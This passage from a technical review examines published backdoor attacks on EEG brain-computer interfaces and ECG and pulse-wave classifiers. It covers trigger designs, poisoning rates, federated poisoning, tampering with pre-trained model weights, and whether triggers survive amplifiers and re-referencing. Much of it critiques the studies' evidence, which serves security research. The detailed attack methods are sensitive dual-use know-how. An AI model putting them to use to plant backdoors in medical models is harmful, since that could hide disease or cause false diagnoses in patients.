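The attacker in these experiments also had more choice than in the 2023 pulse experiments, where all the poisoned data came from one person. Here, the attacker could choose from every source person's trials, and on P300 the selection strategies took very different numbers of trials from different people. Someone who publishes a whole dataset can do this, but a volunteer or clinic contributing a single recording can't.

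An attacker may not know which network the developer will train, so Jiang and colleagues used one network to select the trials to poison and attacked another, this time poisoning 10% of the source data. The ASRs remained far above those of clean models, so the backdoor still worked on the second network. But they did not compare their selection with random choice, so the result does not show that the selection still helped.

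The attack was much weaker when the new user's task differed from the source task. In one experiment, the source people imagined moving their left or right hand, and the new user imagined moving the tongue or right hand. The researchers used a method that aligns each class with its own matrix. With 20% of the data poisoned, choosing the poisoned samples at random gave an ASR of 24.7% on EEGNet, and the best selection strategy gave 29.1%. The researchers suspect that the separate matrices distort the trigger too much.

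### Why ShallowCNN resisted, and what other waveforms did

Jiang and colleagues suggest that ShallowCNN is too small to memorize the trigger well, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same network learned a different trigger easily. On the first motor imagery dataset, random poisoning with the NPP gave an ASR of 5.0%, while a random pulse, which switches on and off irregularly, gave 84.6%.

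The design of ShallowCNN probably matters too. It squares its filtered signals and averages them over time, so it mainly measures signal strength at certain frequencies. Common spatial patterns (CSP), which resisted the pulse in earlier experiments, also measure strength and discard the waveform. When Jiang and colleagues attacked CSP followed by a support vector machine, a traditional classifier, no strategy raised the ASR above 0.4% on either motor imagery dataset. Random poisoning of the same type of classifier with xDAWN, which preserves the time course, gave an ASR of 91.8% on P300 and 32.4% on error feedback.

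The researchers also tried a sine wave and a sawtooth wave, both repeating once a second like their NPP. With random selection at 5% poisoning, the ASRs on EEGNet were:

| Trigger | P300 | Error feedback | Motor imagery 1 | Motor imagery 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPP | 83.2% | 78.1% | 96.6% | 73.4% |
| Sine wave | 94.8% | 94.5% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sawtooth wave | 95.7% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 87.5% |
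| Random pulse | 97.0% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 94.7% |

The NPP was the weakest of the four on every dataset. Jiang and colleagues preferred it because it is easy to generate and reproduce.

The sine-wave results on motor imagery are puzzling because the researchers filtered these data to keep only 8 to 30 Hz, which should remove a steady 1 Hz sine wave almost completely. Either they added the waves after filtering, or the networks learned something the filter left behind, such as a disturbance at the edges of each trial.

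Differences in the signal's average level may help explain why some triggers worked better than others. The researchers scaled every waveform to run from zero to the same maximum, so each one raises the average. The NPP raises it by 20% of that maximum, the sine and sawtooth by about 50%, and the random pulse by about 80%, which roughly matches the order of their success. If the researchers added the waveforms after filtering, a network might have learned little more than to detect that the signal was no longer centred on zero. A real amplifier and filter would remove such an offset. These results show that networks can learn several triggers added to a data file, but they don't show that a slow sine wave entering through an electrode would work.

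### A filter as the trigger

In 2024, Meng and colleagues used a spatial filter as the trigger, which adds no separate waveform. The filter is a square matrix *W* that turns a trial *X* into *WX*, so each new channel is a weighted sum of all the original channels.

*Professor X*, the rival attack, gives a formula for finding such a filter. The attacker looks for the *W* that minimizes

−*L*(*f*(*WX*), *y*) + α · MSE(*WX*, *X*)

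where *L* measures how wrong the classifier *f* is about the true class *y*, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the filtered and original trials. The first term rewards mistakes. The second penalizes visible changes, and α sets the balance between them. To plant the backdoor, the attacker passes a few training trials through the filter and gives them the target label. Applying the same filter to a new trial then activates it.

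The filter changes the power of each channel and the relationships between channels. CSP measures both, so the filter should work against the models that resisted the pulse. Meng and colleagues found that their filter attacks worked on three datasets from different kinds of BCI.

The filter needs a particularly careful control because its formula rewards mistakes even in a model without a backdoor. In a two-class task, every mistake is a prediction of the other class, so a filter that only confuses a clean model could have a high attack success rate. With four classes, confusion alone is less likely to make the model predict one chosen class for almost every input, although a strong distortion can do that.

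An attacker can't deliver this trigger by sending a signal to an electrode. Take a filter for two channels that makes each new channel 95% of itself plus 5% of the other:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Change the filter makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moment, before | 10 µV | −6 µV | |
| First moment, after | 9.2 µV | −5.2 µV | −0.8 and +0.8 µV |
| Second moment, before | 2 µV | 8 µV | |
| Second moment, after | 2.3 µV | 7.7 µV | +0.3 and −0.3 µV |

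The change depends on what the brain is doing at that moment. To imitate the filter from outside, an attacker would have to measure every channel, calculate the changes and send a different correction to each electrode, all in real time. A filter for 56 channels has 3,136 weights. (Electrode gel that spreads between two neighbouring electrodes does mix their signals physically, but nobody could set thousands of weights that way.)

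In software, by contrast, the whole attack is one matrix multiplication on data already in memory. Re-referencing to the average of all channels is also a matrix multiplication, so the malicious step could look like routine processing. Meng and colleagues describe their attacks as very easy to implement, which is fair for an attacker who can already change that software. The attacker would also need to switch the filter on and off while the system runs.

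*Professor X* reports a comparison in which the filter attack fails completely, but this is weak evidence about the original version. The researchers adapted the attack to target every class at once by running the search separately for each class. On four-class motor imagery, the adapted attack's ASR against EEGNet was 24.3%, about the same as chance. But the formula doesn't include the target class, so each search was solving the same problem. If the filters came out much alike, the model was given nearly the same trigger with four different labels and had no way to distinguish the four cases.

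### Correct labels and altered frequencies

All the attacks described so far rely on false labels. A clinician who reviewed a poisoned seizure recording might notice that it was labelled "no seizure", even without spotting the trigger. *Professor X* avoids this risk by keeping the labels correct (clean-label poisoning), and hides its trigger in the strength of selected frequencies. *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, a defence paper by Li, Yang and colleagues, points out that people are poor at seeing small changes in frequency content. The many EEG channels give an attacker more places to hide these changes.

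The attack starts with one real EEG segment from each class, which serves as the trigger for that class. A Fourier transform describes a segment as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in time). At selected electrodes and frequencies, the attacker blends the amplitudes of the recording and the trigger:

new amplitude = (1 − α) × recording's amplitude + α × trigger's amplitude

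The experiments used α = 0.8, so a wave with an amplitude of 10 in the recording and 4 in the trigger gets a new amplitude of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. The attacker leaves the phases unchanged and converts the result back into an ordinary signal.

To poison the training data, the attacker blends each class's trigger only into segments of that class, such as the "seizure" trigger into seizure segments, so every label stays correct. Because the same trigger recurs throughout the poisoned samples of a class, the network learns to associate the trigger's pattern of amplitudes with that class. The attacker can later make the model output any class by blending that class's trigger into a recording. For example, blending the "normal" trigger into a seizure recording can make the model classify it as normal.

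The attacker also has to choose which electrodes and frequencies to alter. The experiments altered half of the electrodes and 10% of the frequencies, and choosing 31 electrodes from 62 already allows about 4.65 × 10¹⁷ combinations, so the researchers searched with reinforcement learning. A small network proposed a set of electrodes and frequencies, the researchers trained a poisoned classifier with it, and the network received a score based on the result. The score was higher when the classifier had high accuracy on clean data and a high ASR. It also favoured frequencies that were spread out, so that no single filter would remove them all, and high frequencies, where people expect noise.

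### What the clean-label attack achieved

The researchers tested three tasks. For emotion recognition, 15 people watched happy, sad and neutral videos. For motor imagery, nine people imagined four types of movement. The third task used recordings from 23 children with epilepsy, which the researchers cut into 41,336 one-second segments from before, during, immediately after and well away from a seizure.

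These are the ASRs against EEGNet at four of the poisoning rates they tested:

| Stated poisoning rate | Emotion | Motor imagery | Seizure phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.6% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 100% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 77.3% | 100% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 84.9% | 100% | 94.4% |

The headline results use a 40% poisoning rate. The true share of poisoned data is probably much smaller, which would make the attack considerably more practical than that figure suggests. The researchers define the rate as poisoned samples divided by training samples, but took all the poisoned samples from one person. For motor imagery, each person supplied 1,152 segments, and seven others supplied the clean training and validation data, so poisoning all of one person's segments would give only about 14%. The 40% most likely means 40% of that person's segments, or about 461, which is 5% to 6% of the combined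 data.

The perfect score on motor imagery is less impressive because clean EEGNet was right only 32.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model had little accuracy to lose, so its near-constant accuracy after poisoning is weak evidence of stealth. The paper is also inconsistent about the ASR on motor imagery, which is 100% in the main results but 36.7% in a later analysis of how many electrodes to alter, at what appear to be the same settings.

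On the seizure data, clean EEGNet chose the correct phase 50.8% of the time. The experiment shows that a backdoor can be built into a classifier of epileptic EEG, but this classifier differs from a hospital's seizure detector. It had to distinguish the moments just before a seizure from those just after, using one second of signal, and it received equal numbers of segments from each phase, whereas a hospital monitor mostly records long stretches without a seizure. The researchers also divided the segments into ten groups and treated each group as a "person", so segments from the same child may have appeared in both training and test data.

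The ASR in these experiments includes trials that already belonged to the target class. With four classes, such trials can contribute at most 25 percentage points of the best result, 94.4%, so the trigger worked on at least 92.5% of the others. At the 5% rate, the same calculation gives a minimum of 55.6%.

A larger uncertainty is how much of this success depends on the backdoor. The trigger is a real segment of the target class, and the attacker copies most of its strength at the chosen frequencies, so a clean model might also assign the altered signal to that class. The reported ASR is exactly 25% for every clean four-class model and 33.3% for every clean three-class model. The scoring method must give these values when the trigger has no effect, so they don't look like measurements of the trigger on a clean model. The problem is smaller for motor imagery, where the clean models could barely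 recognize the real classes. On the emotion and seizure tasks, some of the success may come from the copied signal rather than the backdoor.

The search probably makes the results look better too. As the researchers describe it, they calculated each proposal's score on the test data, which lets the search favour settings that happen to suit those particular trials. It also trains a long series of models on the victim's training data, which an outside data supplier might not have. Choosing electrodes and frequencies at random avoids both problems, and still gave ASRs of 77.1% on emotion, 85.7% on motor imagery and 72.1% on seizure phase. (The paper gives the poisoning rate for this comparison as 10%, but the reinforcement-learning figures beside them match the main results at 40%.)

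The pulse also did well in the same tests. The researchers gave it a different height for each class, and at the 40% rate it reached 81.0% on seizure phase with EEGNet. Against DeepCNN it reached 88.5%, compared with 82.8% for their own attack. The new method's main advantage is therefore concealment, although it also beat the pulse in most of the comparisons.

Concealing the trigger makes the backdoor harder to use. The attacker needs the whole one-second segment to calculate its amplitudes, and must reduce existing activity where the trigger is weaker than the recording. As with the spatial filter, the change depends on the recording, so the attacker can't prepare one waveform and send it to the electrodes. *Professor X* warns that an attacker could steer a patient's wheelchair down a staircase, but its experiments only altered stored recordings.

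The researchers also propose a legitimate use for backdoors. A company selling EEG data could put a different trigger in each customer's copy. If a model trained by someone else responded to one of those triggers, the company would know whose copy had leaked.

*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of choosing channels and frequencies. It selects the electrodes most sensitive to the task and adds a frequency-based trigger to them. On public BCI competition data, it had an average ASR of 97.12%, with 85.16% accuracy on clean samples. That accuracy is much higher than in the experiments on new people, which suggests that a backdoor can work even in a model that does its real task well.

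### Pre-trained models

None of the attacks above begins with a pre-trained model that someone has tampered with and distributed. Jiang and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on transfer learning and found that most altered a pre-trained model's parameters and none involved EEG. In their own study, they poisoned the data instead.

The argument that pre-trained EEG models could contain backdoors therefore relies largely on analogy, particularly with the backdoors that Wang and colleagues built into models for brain scans and ECGs in 2020. The transfer experiments make the analogy more plausible because they show that an EEG network can learn a trigger from some people's data and respond to it in another person's. Fine-tuning on the new user's clean data often weakened that response without removing it.

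However, the large EEG models that developers now adapt often learn first from unlabelled recordings, for example by filling in missing stretches of signal. With no labels to falsify at that stage, an attacker would have to tie the trigger to the model's internal representation of the signal, and that link would have to survive when a developer adapted the model to a task. If several participants trained a model jointly, updates from the honest ones could dilute the effect of the poisoning. The data-poisoning experiments here don't test either situation. Bagley and colleagues consider the overall amount of research on neurotechnology security worryingly small given how fast the devices are advancing.

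## What has been shown against ECG models?

ECG researchers have tampered with pre-trained models and poisoned models that several participants train together, two attacks that EEG researchers have so far left largely untested. The ECG experiments also raise the question of whether the attacker wants a false alarm about a healthy heart or a missed diagnosis in a sick one, a distinction that matters less for a speller or a wheelchair. As in the EEG studies so far, the researchers added their triggers to stored recordings on a computer.

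### A cosine wave read as atrial fibrillation

Chang and colleagues put a backdoor in a 13-layer convolutional network that they trained on the single-lead recordings of the 2017 PhysioNet challenge. The backdoor's target class was atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting properly. They assume the attacker is a criminal with malware in the data store who can alter some of the training and test recordings but knows nothing about the model.

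The trigger is a piece of a cosine wave with an amplitude of 25 (no unit given) and a length of either 2% or 5% of the recording. In a 30-second recording at 300 samples per second, the shorter trigger covers 180 of the 9,000 samples and lasts 0.6 seconds, which is less than one heartbeat at 75 beats per minute. Because the length is a percentage, the 2% trigger lasts 0.18 seconds in a 9-second recording and 1.2 seconds in a one-minute recording.

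With 5% of the training set poisoned, the shorter trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.67%, and accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 1% poisoned, the ASR was 0%, and with 10% poisoned and the longer trigger it was nearly 100%. Chang and colleagues repeated each trial five times with new random triggers and new random selections of recordings to poison.

They don't report how a clean model responds to the trigger, but the 0% partly makes up for this. The model with 1% poisoning had evidently not learned the trigger, and the wave alone did not make it answer "AF". The success at 5% is therefore very likely due to the backdoor. (The score of exactly 0% suggests that, as in the transfer-learning study on EEG, the count left out recordings that the model misread without a trigger.)

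The small loss of accuracy is harder to interpret because the classes are very unequal in size. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *TF-C Pretrain ECG* that the challenge data contain far fewer AF recordings than recordings of the other rhythms. If AF made up a tenth of the recordings, relabelling another 5% of the data as AF would enlarge that class by about half, which a developer who counted the labels might notice. Under the same assumption, if the two-point loss fell entirely on AF recordings, the model would miss about 20 more in every 100 of them. Balanced classification accuracy would reveal such a loss, but Chang and colleagues report only plain accuracy.

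### When some of the participants are dishonest

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants and averages the changed models that they return. With the common method that Chang and colleagues used, called FedAvg, the new model is

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the set of weights that participant *k* returns, *n*ₖ is the number of recordings it trained on and *n* is the total for the round. If 4 of 20 equal participants raise a weight by 1 and the other 16 leave it alone, the average rises by only 0.2, which is how honest participants dilute the poison.

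Chang and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of training with 100 participants. In each round, 20 randomly chosen participants each made two small updates, using 32 recordings at a time. The model trained without poison was right 70.2% of the time, 15 percentage points less than the model trained in one place. The table gives their results, and its third column multiplies the first two to give the poisoned share of all the data if every participant holds the same amount.

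| Dishonest participants (of 100) | Share of their data poisoned | Share of all data poisoned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2% | 63.1% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 60.3% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 40% | 8% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 10% | 3% | 71.1% | 24.2% |
| 30 | 20% | 6% | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| 30 | 40% | 12% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 5% | 63.9% | 17.0% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% | 61.1% | 47.9% |
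| 50 | 40% | 20% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that even low poisoning rates give an ASR "sufficient to cause severe impacts". Their figures don't support this well. Their lowest setting assumes that 20 of 100 hospitals are dishonest or compromised, and the trigger still fails more than three-quarters of the time. Poisoning 5% of the data gave an ASR of 97.67% when the model was trained in one place. When training was spread across hospitals, the same overall share gave 17.0%, and 20% gave 71.0%.

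Chang and colleagues also describe the loss of accuracy as modest and give a drop of 3.8 points as an example. But six of the nine poisoned models lost more than 6 points, and one lost almost 10. A hospital could well notice losses that large if it compared the model with an earlier version. Two of the poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the clean one, so chance seems to move these results by several points. Chance may also be why the attack success rate does not rise steadily with the number of dishonest participants, although Chang and colleagues say it does. At 10% poisoning, the rate was lowest when half of the participants were dishonest. Only the share of data that each dishonest participant poisoned had a consistent effect.

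Even a low ASR can do harm, because someone with a handheld recorder could try again. If every attempt had an independent 22.8% chance, five attempts would produce at least one false AF result 73% of the time, although a trigger that fails on a person's first recording may well fail on others from the same person. The federated model was also much less accurate than the central one to begin with, and longer training might have improved its accuracy and strengthened the backdoor. The experiment is good evidence that a large group of dishonest participants can plant a partly reliable backdoor, but not that a single hospital could.

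### Changing the model instead of the data

The attack in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* needs no access to anyone's training data. The attacker downloads a public model, changes some of its weights and republishes it. A developer then keeps the model's early layers fixed and retrains the rest for a new task.

Wang and colleagues first run ordinary public recordings through the model and rank its neurons by activity. They choose neurons that are fairly quiet but not the quietest. A defender who removes idle neurons would start with the quietest, and retraining on clean data would probably change the busy ones.

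Next, they design the trigger by filling a short window with random values and adjusting these step by step until the chosen neurons respond strongly. At the same time, they keep the altered recording easy for an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct ordinary recordings, to reproduce, because a defender could use one to screen out strange inputs.

Finally, they have to retrain the model without the original data. For each class, they average many public recordings and adjust the result until the model assigns it to that class with nearly full confidence. They train the model on these artificial examples, with and without the trigger, and change only the weights that matter a lot for the trigger and little for ordinary inputs. For the ECG models, all of this took about half an hour.

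Inspecting the training data can't expose this attack. But unlike someone who poisons data, the attacker has to persuade developers to use the altered model. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which layers the developer will keep fixed, which data poisoning doesn't require.

The ECG experiments used 100,389 heartbeats from 44 recordings in the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, and each model had to sort single beats into five types. Wang and colleagues used two networks designed for images. They drew each heartbeat as a curve for one and rearranged the measurements into a square grid for the other. The target class was "normal", so the attack makes the model label an arrhythmia as a normal beat.

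| Model's input | ASR, original data | ASR, held-out data | Clean accuracy | Loss of accuracy, relative to the genuine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements in a grid | 91.3% | 98.4% | 90.8% | 1.5% |
| Picture of the trace | 94.7% | 99.8% | 78.2% | 2.8% |

These rates probably overstate the backdoor's effect. About 89% of the beats in the 44 recordings are normal. If the test data kept that proportion, a program that called every beat normal would have an accuracy close to the first model's and well above the second's. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many arrhythmias the models detect without a trigger, and any arrhythmia they would have missed anyway may be counted as a success for the attack.

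A comparison by Wang and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They repeated the attack on the picture-based model with randomly chosen neurons. The resulting trigger did not change the value of its target neuron, yet the model still classified 71.4% of the held-out beats with the trigger as "normal", compared with 97.5% when they chose the neurons carefully. Retraining may have tied the trigger to "normal" through other neurons, or the model may have classified many of these beats as normal even without the trigger. Testing the trigger on the genuine model would have shown which explanation was correct.

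### ECG data in general time-series papers

Other ECG results come from papers on time series in general, which test an attack on about a dozen public datasets, including some ECG data. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used 13 datasets, two of them ECG. (This is a different Jiang from the one who studied poisoned EEG in transfer learning.) One, ECG5000, consists of 5,000 single heartbeats of 140 points each, all from one 20-hour recording of a patient with severe heart failure. The other has more than one channel.

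The paper's main attack trains a second network, a generator, to produce a different trigger for every recording. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier. The generator learns to make changes that push the classifier towards the target class, and the classifier then learns to associate those changes with that class. No change may exceed 10% of the range between the recording's lowest and highest points. On ECG5000, the triggers averaged about 1% of that range (as a root mean square).

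They compared this with simpler triggers, including an imitation of mains hum, which they chose because power lines often leave such noise in real ECGs. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training data. The table gives the range across three types of network.

| Trigger | ECG5000, clean accuracy | ECG5000, ASR | Multichannel ECG, clean accuracy | Multichannel ECG, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9–94.6% | – | 86.2–87.4% | – |
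| Fixed pattern at the start | 86.9–88.9% | 55.2–56.1% | 82.0–83.7% | 58.6–62.4% |
| Imitation mains hum | 88.5–89.8% | 74.7–76.2% | 81.0–82.3% | 77.4–80.1% |
| Generated, victim trains the model | 89.0–89.5% | 84.1–89.0% | 81.5–83.0% | 80.5–83.7% |
| Generated, attacker trains the model | 92.0–92.7% | 99.5–100% | 84.7–85.5% | 100% |

The near-perfect results require an attacker who trains the model and then gives it away. An attacker who can only add poisoned recordings to someone else's data gets noticeably worse results and lowers the model's accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. A generated trigger, like the frequency-based EEG trigger, depends on the recording it alters. The hum trigger doesn't, but ECG filters are designed to remove hum.

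*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the generator attack on eight datasets with randomly chosen target classes. The attack's average ASR was below 50% on seven of them. Jiang, Ma and colleagues had always used the first class in each dataset as the target, so their high ECG figures may depend on that choice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attack fails when its trigger alters frequencies that the model largely ignores, and they found that these frequencies differ between types of network.

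*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the most recent of these ECG results. It assumes an attacker who has a trained model but doesn't know what data it was trained on. The attacker takes any unrelated time series and alters them until the model assigns some to each of its classes, then uses them as a makeshift training set. Further training makes the model assign triggered examples to the target class while leaving its responses to other examples unchanged.

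With a fixed trigger, the results were:

| Network | ECG200, accuracy before and after | ECG200, ASR | ECG5000, accuracy before and after | ECG5000, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 87.0% → 83.0% | 54.7% | 94.2% → 93.9% | 100% |
| LSTM-FCN | 87.0% → 78.0% | 76.6% | 94.2% → 94.5% | 72.1% |
| MACNN | 86.0% → 86.0% | 54.7% | 93.9% → 88.1% | 92.9% |
| TCN | 89.0% → 87.0% | 100% | 93.3% → 81.6% | 91.5% |

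In the best cases, the attack controls a heartbeat classifier almost without trace, even though the attacker has never seen a heartbeat from the classifier's training data. But the attack is unreliable. The trigger that imitates mains hum did much worse, with ASRs as low as 3.7% on ECG5000. With three of the five triggers, MACNN had an ASR of 100% on that dataset but an accuracy of exactly 58.4% each time. It was almost certainly putting every beat in the same class, which any test would reveal.

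That 58.4% implies that one class makes up the same share of the ECG5000 test beats. The weakest attack in the 2022 study by Jiang, Ma and colleagues, a fixed pattern, scored 55% to 56%. If they targeted this class and counted beats that already belonged to it, a trigger with no effect would have scored about 58%.

These earlier studies undercut the claim by Chang and colleagues that their experiment pioneered the study of backdoors on ECG data. Wang and colleagues had built an ECG backdoor in 2020. The 2022 paper had also described an attack that poisoned ECG training data, and Chang and colleagues cite that paper as their reason for expecting ECG attacks to work. *BadTime* (2025), a study of backdoors in forecasting models, identifies a method called BackTransfer as the first attack on pre-trained time-series classifiers, and this is probably the method by Wang and colleagues. The work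 by Chang and colleagues does appear to be new in attacking the diagnosis of a rhythm from a whole recording instead of a single beat, and in testing federated training.

### Foundation models and pulse waves

There seems to be no published backdoor in an ECG foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many different tasks. The closest work is on medical foundation models more generally. *BAPLe++* (2026) describes an attack on prompt learning, in which a developer trains only a small add-on, called a prompt, that adapts the large model to a task. The attacker either offers to train the prompt as a service or publishes a poisoned one for others to download. The attack doesn't change the large model's weights, so checking them for alterations would not reveal it. The same approach might work on an ECG model that developers adapt with prompts, but this is only an inference from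 similarity.

Heart signals can also identify people. Photoplethysmography (PPG) uses light to follow the pulse of blood under the skin, as many smartwatches do, and the shape of the wave differs enough between people for a device to recognise its owner. In *Deceptive Waves*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) built what they believe is the first backdoor in a PPG identity check. Their trigger is a designed variation in the pulse wave, and they report that it worked on three datasets. Because the attack targets access control, it is not evidence that a backdoor can make a diagnostic model miss disease.

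### False alarms and missed diagnoses

| Experiment | What the model classifies | Target class | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, one training site | Whole recordings | Atrial fibrillation | False alarm |
| Chang and colleagues, federated | Whole recordings | Atrial fibrillation | False alarm |
| Wang and colleagues | Single beats | Normal | Missed diagnosis |
| Jiang, Ma and colleagues | ECG5000 and multichannel ECG | First class in the dataset | Not stated |
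| Dong and colleagues | Single beats | Not named | Not stated |

Chang and colleagues chose AF because turning other rhythms into AF could cause false alarms. In their survey, they suggest that a false alarm might appeal to a patient hoping to move up a surgery waiting list or a practitioner billing for unnecessary treatment. They also mention patients who would want to hide a disease because of its stigma. A false alarm gives a doctor a reason to check the trace, and a cardiologist could often see that the rhythm was regular. After a "normal" result, no one may check the trace, especially if the software is meant to save someone from reading every recording. Missing AF is generally the more dangerous error because AF can cause strokes.

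The only ECG evidence for a backdoor that hides disease therefore comes from Wang and colleagues, whose experiment has the weakest baseline. The cosine trigger may work just as well in reverse, and other research gives some support for this. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* tested both directions on hospital records and got similar results. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports altering recordings from the same 2017 challenge so that normal rhythm was classified as AF and AF as normal, though without a backdoor.

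But reversing the attack leaves less suitable data to poison. An attacker who wants false alarms can use thousands of recordings without AF. An attacker who wants to hide AF would ideally add the trigger to AF recordings and label them "normal", but there are few AF recordings. If AF again makes up a tenth of the data, poisoning 5% of the total would use up half of them. The model would then have half as many correct examples of AF to learn from, and its clean accuracy on AF would probably suffer. The attacker could avoid this by adding AF recordings from elsewhere, or by poisoning other abnormal rhythms and hoping that the trigger also worked on AF. Chang and colleagues tested neither approach, though an experiment with "normal" as the target would be easy to run on the same data.

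### From one lead to twelve

Most of these results come from a single channel, and many concern a single heartbeat. Hospitals usually diagnose from 12 leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different directions. A standard recording lasts about 10 seconds, so a trigger 2% of that length would last 0.2 seconds.

In a data file, an attacker could put the trigger into one lead or all of them. One lead is only a twelfth of the input, so a network might give the trigger less weight, or it might learn it anyway because nothing else in the poisoned samples predicts the label as well. The multichannel results from Jiang, Ma and colleagues suggest that extra channels don't prevent a backdoor, but they say little about a clinical 12-lead model. (Through real electrodes, the attacker would also have less choice, because the leads share electrodes and a disturbance at one of them appears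 in several leads.)

The diagnoses also rely on different evidence. A rhythm such as AF shows up in the timing of the beats, which a single lead captures well, while doctors recognise a heart attack partly by which leads show a change. A false heart attack alarm would therefore need a plausible pattern across the leads to convince anyone who checked the trace, but the cosine trigger changes the model's answer without producing such a pattern.

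Many 12-lead models also report several findings at once; AliveCor's recorder, for example, can return 39. Every ECG experiment described here used a model that picks one class from a short list, so choosing "normal" rules out everything else. With separate findings, an attacker who suppressed "atrial fibrillation" might leave "irregular rhythm" in place, and the contradiction could reveal the attack. To make a sick patient look healthy, the trigger would have to suppress every related finding together.

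## Does a trigger survive electrodes, amplifiers and filters?

A trigger edited into a file skips the first part of the recording chain. The spatial filter that Meng and colleagues used in 2024 enters even later, in the signal-processing software. A trigger from outside the device would have to pass through every stage, and each stage could shrink it or change it into something the model never learned.

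Digital filtering is less of an obstacle to a trigger than the electrodes and amplifier. A developer normally applies the same filters to the training data and to live recordings, so they distort the poisoned samples and the live trigger in the same way, and the model learns whatever remains of the trigger. The electrodes and amplifier may alter the live trigger in ways the training data doesn't reflect, because the poisoned recordings probably came from another laboratory's equipment and the attacker added the trigger after amplification.

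Numbers below that come without a named study are calculations for idealised components, not measurements.

### Interference that reaches every electrode

An EEG or ECG amplifier enlarges the difference between the voltages at two points. If one electrode picks up a body signal *s* plus interference *n*, and the other picks up only *n*, the difference is (*s* + *n*) − *n* = *s*, so the interference cancels. Engineers call *n* a common-mode signal, and they call the amplifier's ability to cancel it common-mode rejection.

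Real amplifiers let through a little of the signal common to both electrodes. An amplifier with a common-mode rejection of 100 decibels amplifies the difference between the electrodes 100,000 times more than the common signal. Interference of 10 millivolts on both electrodes therefore has the same effect as a difference of 0.1 microvolts between them, which is negligible beside an EEG of 5 to 300 microvolts.

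This is bad news for the simplest physical version of the pulse attack, in which interference washes over the whole head. But cancellation is rarely that good in practice, as the mains hum in many recordings shows. One reason is that electrodes don't all touch the skin equally well. If two contacts differ in impedance (their resistance to alternating current) by Δ*Z*, and the amplifier's input impedance is *Z*, a common voltage *V* produces a false difference of about

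*V* × Δ*Z* / *Z*

With a mismatch of 10 kilohms and an input impedance of 100 megohms, the same 10 millivolts adds 1 microvolt of interference, ten times as much as the amplifier lets through. The wires also differ in length and position, so they pick up different amounts of interference.

The recorded disturbance depends on the differences between electrodes, so its size and even its sign could vary between channels. The main pulse experiments instead added an identical pulse to every channel. That pattern is physically possible because EEG systems often measure every electrode against one shared reference electrode, so a voltage *v* at the reference appears as −*v* in every channel. An attacker who wanted identical pulses would have to disturb that one electrode, not the whole head.

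### Subtracting the average

Identical pulses then face re-referencing. Suppose a recording has *C* channels and *m* of them contain a pulse *p*. The average of all channels contains (*m*/*C*)*p*. When the software subtracts it, the channels with the pulse keep

*p* − (*m*/*C*)*p* = (1 − *m*/*C*)*p*

and the other channels, which had no pulse, now contain −(*m*/*C*)*p*.

| Channels with the pulse | Pulse left in those channels | Pulse in the other channels |
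|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −10% |
| 20% | 80% | −20% |
| 30% | 70% | −30% |
| 50% | 50% | −50% |
| 100% | 0% | – |

Subtracting the average of all channels from each channel removes a pulse that is identical on every channel, however strong it is, but barely shrinks a pulse on only a few. If *m* of the *C* channels have the same pulse, its remaining strength, measured as its squared size summed over all channels, is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*/*C*). This is greatest when half of the channels have the pulse.

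Meng and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem in their 2023 journal version. An attacker who knows that the software will subtract a particular channel, such as the one at the top of the head, can put the pulse only on that channel, and the subtraction adds an inverted copy to all the others. An attacker who doesn't know can put the pulse on only some of the channels, so that at least part of it survives whatever the software subtracts.

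They tested the second idea by adding pulses to a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the channels. In the 22-channel motor imagery data, 10% is about two channels. They report attack success rates (ASRs) similar to or higher than those for pulses on all channels.

The 2020 preprint's results are less favorable to an attacker, even though it used about twice the poisoning rate. As Meng and colleagues reduced the share of channels with pulses, DeepCNN's ASR on P300 fell from 98.65% to 57.31%. Using fewer channels can therefore make the attack much less successful on some models, though it generally didn't.

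Neither version reports that the researchers re-referenced the data in this test. The test shows that a model can learn a pulse from a few channels, and the algebra shows that such a pulse would survive re-referencing, but the test doesn't establish that a model can learn the pulse from re-referenced data. The researchers also chose the channels at random, whereas interference near one side of the head would more likely affect a cluster of neighbouring electrodes, and might affect a different cluster next time.

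A separate test in the journal version did apply average re-referencing, to data for EEGNet, and in most cases it had little effect on the attack. The pulses can't have been identical on every channel before re-referencing, because subtracting the average would have removed them and the ASR would have dropped to that of a model receiving no trigger. Either the pulses were on only some channels, or the researchers added them after re-referencing. The journal version doesn't include enough detail to tell which. The result is good evidence that the attack survives re-referencing if the pulses were on only some channels, but it is no evidence of this if they were added afterwards.

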